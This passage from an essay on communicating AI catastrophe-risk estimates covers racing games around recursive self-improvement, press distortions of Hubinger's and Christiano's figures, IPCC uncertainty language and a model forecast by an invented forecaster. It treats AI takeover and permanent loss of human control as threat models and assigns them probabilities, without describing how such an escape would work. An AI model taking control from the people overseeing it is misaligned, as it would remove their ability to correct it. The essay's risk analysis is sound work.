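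The kind of agreement that would help depends on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma each side gains by cheating, so a treaty needs inspections and penalties. In the flammable house each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so, so inspections may be enough. If the risks add up and *r* is above 1, a government will hold off without any treaty once it believes this, so the useful thing to do is to convince it.

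Players who are uncertain about *r* may therefore not know which game they are in. Suppose the risk of disaster after a crossing is between 5% and 50%. If a disaster would be four times as bad as RSI would be good, *r* lies between 0.2 and 2, which covers all three games in the table. If the disaster is extinction and a player counts it as 100 times as bad, even a 5% risk puts *r* at 5. Such a player should start only if it expects its rival to start anyway and believes that a second process would add little to the danger.

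Averaging can hide this. Suppose the risks add up, and both players think that *r* is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/2. Neither value produces a dilemma. At 1/4 both would start and each would gain 1/2, and at 3/2 both would hold off and get 0. But if they have to choose before they know *r*, they will act on the average, 7/8, which puts them in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both start and each can expect to lose 3/4. If they could find out *r* first, each could expect to gain 1/4 instead, so waiting would be worth as much to each of them as the whole benefit of RSI.

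## How to state the estimate so that its condition is understood

Evan Hubinger gave his risk estimate of more than 10% in one post and explained in another that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, not present models. The first post had more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, which cites the BBC. Journalists' handling of the two posts shows how easily a risk estimate is separated from its condition.

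### Hubinger's figure in the press

Several outlets reported both posts, including Fox LA and International Business Times, which quoted from the second. Others kept the qualification but changed it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, mentioned that current risks are low, but rounded "more than 10%" to 10% and added that the figure applied "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not said. Western Standard changed "low" to "minimal" in *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*. It also misplaced a quotation, so that Hubinger's claim became a more than 10% chance that researchers believe AI could kill everyone.

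Axios, Harford and Scripps News, which carried a CNN report, gave the figure without the second post. Axios did list runaway self-improvement among researchers' fears, but did not connect it to Hubinger's number. Someone who read only these articles could easily think he was talking about existing models. If those models caused the whole 10% and the risk stayed constant, the chance of extinction in the first year alone would be about 1%, which Hubinger does not believe.

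Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers are on a current plane, so the comparison distinguishes current technology from the next generation, which the article's account of Hubinger fails to do. The passengers would be right to be alarmed about Boeing's plans but would have no new reason to get off the plane.

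Some reports credited the figure to Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation Hubinger was responding to. Coxon's thread, as Fox LA quoted it, gave a deadline, "by the end of the decade", but no percentage. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, although the summary below it credited Hubinger and gave his ten years. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030.

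The Canadian newspaper L'Express also attributed a 10% risk within ten years to Coxon. This may not be a mistake. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), Coxon gave the same figure himself three days after Hubinger's post, on the condition that AI companies don't get things in check. Readers therefore met several versions of what looked like one estimate:

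| Report | Figure | Credited to | Deadline | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox LA | Over 10% | Hubinger | Ten years | Present models pose a low risk |
| Maxwell | 10% | Hubinger | Ten years | Current risks are low; no proper safeguards |
| Axios | Over 10% | Hubinger | Ten years | None |
| Scripps News | Over 10% | Hubinger | Ten years | None |
| Chen, headline | 10% | Coxon | 2030 | None |
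| TMZ | 10% | Coxon | Ten years | AI companies don't get things in check |

### Christiano's footnote and his coin flip

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) also separated his numbers from his most quotable sentence. He warned, without giving a probability, that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most could then die. He gave percentages only in a footnote, where he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures a way of stating his subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model behind them.

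Axios quoted the warning intact but left out the footnote. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* kept both conditions in the article, but in its headline he warned that AI could "kill" most people. Without the footnote, readers had to guess what Christiano meant by a "meaningful risk" in "the very near term", and they missed that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, his figures imply a risk of about 11.5% over the following two, or roughly 6% a year.

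In November, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) provides a transcript. He began by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and that nobody has a model or past cases from which to calculate it. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he said, the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because developers will not go at full speed, but he thinks it remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

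The coin flip soon lost its condition:

- El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) presented it as the plain probability of a takeover in the coming years.
- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved*, wrote that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. Christiano had been describing the most reckless way to build AI, and his period was three years. Wilkins quoted the original sentence two paragraphs later.
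- Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for the 80,000 Hours podcast and admires Christiano, said the risk was perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. By the end of the same sentence, he was talking about driving the risk "down from 50%".

Christiano's remark about causes of death changed even more in retelling. He told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room is an AI accident. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted this accurately but left out Christiano's warning that any number is a subjective opinion. Antena 3's Romanian report, *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, turned the remark into a warning that many people will most likely die in the near future. The blogger twyman wrote that, according to Christiano, most people will die from an AI-related event before the end of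 the decade.

The most likely cause of someone's death can still be unlikely to kill them. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 20% chance each of dying of heart disease and of cancer, and a 35% chance of dying of one of many other causes. AI is the most likely single cause, but there is a 75% chance that something else will kill her, perhaps decades from now.

A week after the first lecture, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quoted him correctly, but the headline shortened this to "about 10%". Next to the 4% in his September footnote, the headline suggests that his estimate had more than doubled in two months. It may have, since he found recent developments extremely alarming. But his remark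 is also compatible with no change, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio. It is four times as large as 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times as large as 4%.

In the same interview, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Dividing his 10% by this one-third (to get 30%) doesn't give his estimate of the risk given superintelligence, because the two numbers have different conditions. The one-third applies only if nobody slows down, whereas the 10% allows for some precautions, since he said the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without any.

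A news report can keep the conditions attached to an estimate. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) tied the coin-flip estimate to the fastest possible development, recalled the 4% and 15% estimates, and included Christiano's remark that any figure is a subjective opinion. It also reported his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration, which is close to being a regime weight. He now puts that chance at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, although he has little confidence in the data.

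These cases suggest that it is better to lead with the headline estimate. Hubinger's ">10%" was still his own estimate after reporters cut the explanation, but Christiano's coin flip became a claim he had not made. If Maria, the invented forecaster with a headline estimate of 10.2%, says "24% if AI starts building its own successors" and a journalist drops the condition, the public hears a risk more than twice her actual estimate. If she says "10%, mostly from AI that builds its own successors" and the journalist drops the second half, readers still get her overall estimate, though without the reason for it.

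### What experiments show about ranges and words

Forecasters may avoid giving a range for fear that people will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

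Words for probability also mean different things to different people. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the IPCC, the UN climate panel. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. Readers took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones and helped them tell the terms apart.

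On this evidence, Maria should write the number next to any word such as "unlikely", and she probably won't lose much trust by adding a range. But the evidence only partly applies to her estimate. Migration figures have a true value that better data could reveal, and people have long experience of such statistics. Maria's range for the risk after a crossing, 5% to 50%, reflects a lack of any data. With a range that wide, readers might ignore her or choose whichever end they prefer.

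The experiments also measured trust and the interpretation of single terms, but not whether readers remember the condition attached to an estimate. Researchers could test that cheaply by showing one group a 10% estimate alone, a second group the same estimate with its condition, and a third group a full table. A day later, they would ask everyone how dangerous today's models are, and what the risk would be if AI never began to build its own successors. If the second group did no better than the first, forecasters would need a different way to convey the condition.

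### Sea-level rise as a model

The IPCC distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. You can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also give each of two boxers you know nothing about a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence, because watching them train could change your estimate.

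On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%. Christiano's 15% over three years would count as unlikely, yet in November he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". Both words can be correct even if his estimate had not changed, because in everyday speech a "high risk" also reflects how bad the outcome would be. For example, most people would refuse to board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing, even though a crash would be "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

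The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change applied these distinctions to the sea level. It gave the following rises by 2100, compared with the average for 1995–2014:

| Emissions | Likely range | Outcome shown separately, with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | Almost 2 m |

The last column exists because scientists do not understand well enough how the great ice sheets might break up. The IPCC gave no probability for a rise of almost two metres, but wrote that nobody can rule it out. It did not know enough to extend the likely range to two metres, but omitting the outcome would have left out the case that matters most to someone planning a nuclear power station on the coast. The likely range is enough for decisions with lower stakes, such as building a beach hut.

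Each range holds only for the level of emissions in its row heading, so a reader who finds "0.63–1.01 m" will almost certainly see that it belongs to very high emissions. Row headings are just as useful for AI. Forecasters can give the risk if a regime crossing occurs and the risk if it doesn't in separate rows.

The low-confidence column is harder to copy because the poorly understood part makes up almost all of Maria's estimate. Crossings account for 9.6 of her 10.2 percentage points, whereas in the sea-level table the poorly understood part is an addition to a well-studied range. If she followed the IPCC exactly, she would report a risk of about 1% without a crossing and write that nobody can rule out a catastrophe after one. Someone who puts the risk after a crossing at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with that sentence. She therefore has to give a number for the part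 she knows least about and state clearly how little she knows. For a general audience, "nobody has evidence from real cases" is clearer than "very low confidence", which people may hear as "very low risk".

### A model statement at three lengths

A complete statement needs an event, a deadline, the weight given to each regime, the risk in each regime, the basis of each number, and what would change the estimate. It should also name the person whose opinion it is. Hubinger and Christiano both spoke for themselves, but headlines identified them by their connections to Anthropic and OpenAI.

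In one sentence, Maria could write:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from people by the end of 2036, nearly all of it from future AI that builds its own successors.

This leaves out the regime weight and both conditional risks. A reader still learns what might happen, by when, and which kind of AI Maria is worried about. The statement is still true if an editor cuts everything after "2036".

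In a paragraph, she has room for the missing numbers:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from people by the end of 2036. Most of this risk depends on whether AI systems begin to build better successors with almost no human help, and whether progress then keeps accelerating without more staff or chips. I think there is a 40% chance of this happening by then. If it does, I put the risk of catastrophe by that date at about one in four. If it doesn't, I put it at about 1%, which includes the risk from stronger models that people have yet to build. Measurements of AI research support the 40% to some extent. The one in four is a personal judgement, because nobody has seen AI of this kind, and other informed people would give anything from 5% to 50%.

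The table adds ranges, reasons and possible updates:

| By the end of 2036 | Maria's figure | Reasonable range | Basis | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development crosses the boundary | 40% | 25–75% | Measured acceleration at one company, and judgement about whether it will continue | Up if AI takes over more of the research and progress keeps accelerating; down if progress slows |
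| Catastrophe, if it does | 24% | 5–50% | Judgement; no real cases | Down if alignment methods keep working on models that AI helped to build; up if they begin to fail |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 1% | 0.1–5% | Tests and incidents for present models, judgement for later ones | Up after an incident that people could barely contain; down if serious incidents become rarer as models improve |
| **Catastrophe, overall** | **About 10%** | **1–39%** | Arithmetic from the rows above | 24% if a crossing happens, 1% if it becomes clear that none will |

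Nobody can tell a 24% risk from a 25% one, so Maria rounds to 25% in the paragraph. She keeps the 24% in the table so that readers can repeat the calculation. In the last cell, she records how she will revise her estimate after a crossing.

"My p(doom) is 10%" would be less informative, because Tom, whose headline estimate matches hers, could say the same. His one-sentence statement would be that AI will probably not start building its own successors by 2036, but that if it does, the result will almost certainly be catastrophe. A minister who heard both one-sentence statements would know to ask her two advisers why they disagree about what happens after AI starts building its own successors.

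### Objections to stating a number this way

Some critics think any number gives the speaker unearned authority. Gold made this complaint about Hubinger, and Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that p(doom) estimates are vague intuitions and fears disguised as quantities. They want the people who receive these estimates, above all policymakers, to understand that no validated method produced them, but they don't ask researchers to stop using probabilities.

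Maria's table helps with this because it labels the most important number "judgement". But the table can also make the problem worse, because four rows of figures look more scientific than a remark on social media, and a busy official may copy the total without checking its basis. Rounding helps a little, and so does giving the number and admitting that it is a judgement in the same sentence, as Maria does with her one in four.

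Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. Nobody could prove Maria's 24% wrong, even after a crossing, because one outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Her 40% is a little easier to assess because, although a single decade cannot refute it either, people can watch for the acceleration it predicts and check her record on nearer milestones. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts hand-waving in casual conversation but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes laws. Maria has no such chain for what follows a crossing, and her table makes this clear to legislators.

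Harford also questions whether people exchange p(doom) figures to make better decisions at all. He observes that forecasts also serve as small talk, bids for attention and ways to build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI planned to execute. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king. In September 2026, some people suspected AI companies of similar self-interest. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the companies' messaging could be "PR and marketing" before their share listings.

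No format can prove that a speaker is sincere, but someone who only wants attention has little reason to publish what would lower her estimate, and listeners can hold her to it if she does. Maria's statement also gives people something to discuss besides the total, such as how companies would notice a crossing and what they would do next. Harford worries that numbers replace that discussion, and a 10% given on its own often does replace it.

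He also fears that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is some reassurance that attention to one AI risk doesn't distract from another, but the experiments did not cover nuclear war or pandemics, and reading a few headlines is very different from living through weeks of alarming news.

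Another objection is that nobody will repeat a detailed statement intact, and the coverage of Hubinger and Christiano largely supports it. Reporters ignored a footnote and often missed a second post. But Axios and Mint both reproduced Christiano's two-sentence warning with its conditions, probably because it was short and in plain English. Forecasters should write the short version themselves, put the condition in the same sentence as the number, and keep the table for people who ask. This will sometimes fail, as Wiblin's introduction shows, but the forecaster can then at least point to a sentence she published at the time.

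Forecasters can avoid the trouble numbers cause by using only words when every plausible reading leads to the same decision, for example that a company should lock its laboratory. Words are not enough for a government that has to decide whether a delay of several years is justified, because readers can interpret them very differently. Most newspaper readers saw Christiano's September statement without numbers. One reader might take a "meaningful risk" to mean 1% and another 40%, and both could agree with him without noticing that they disagreed with each other. Anthropic's "low" has the same drawback.
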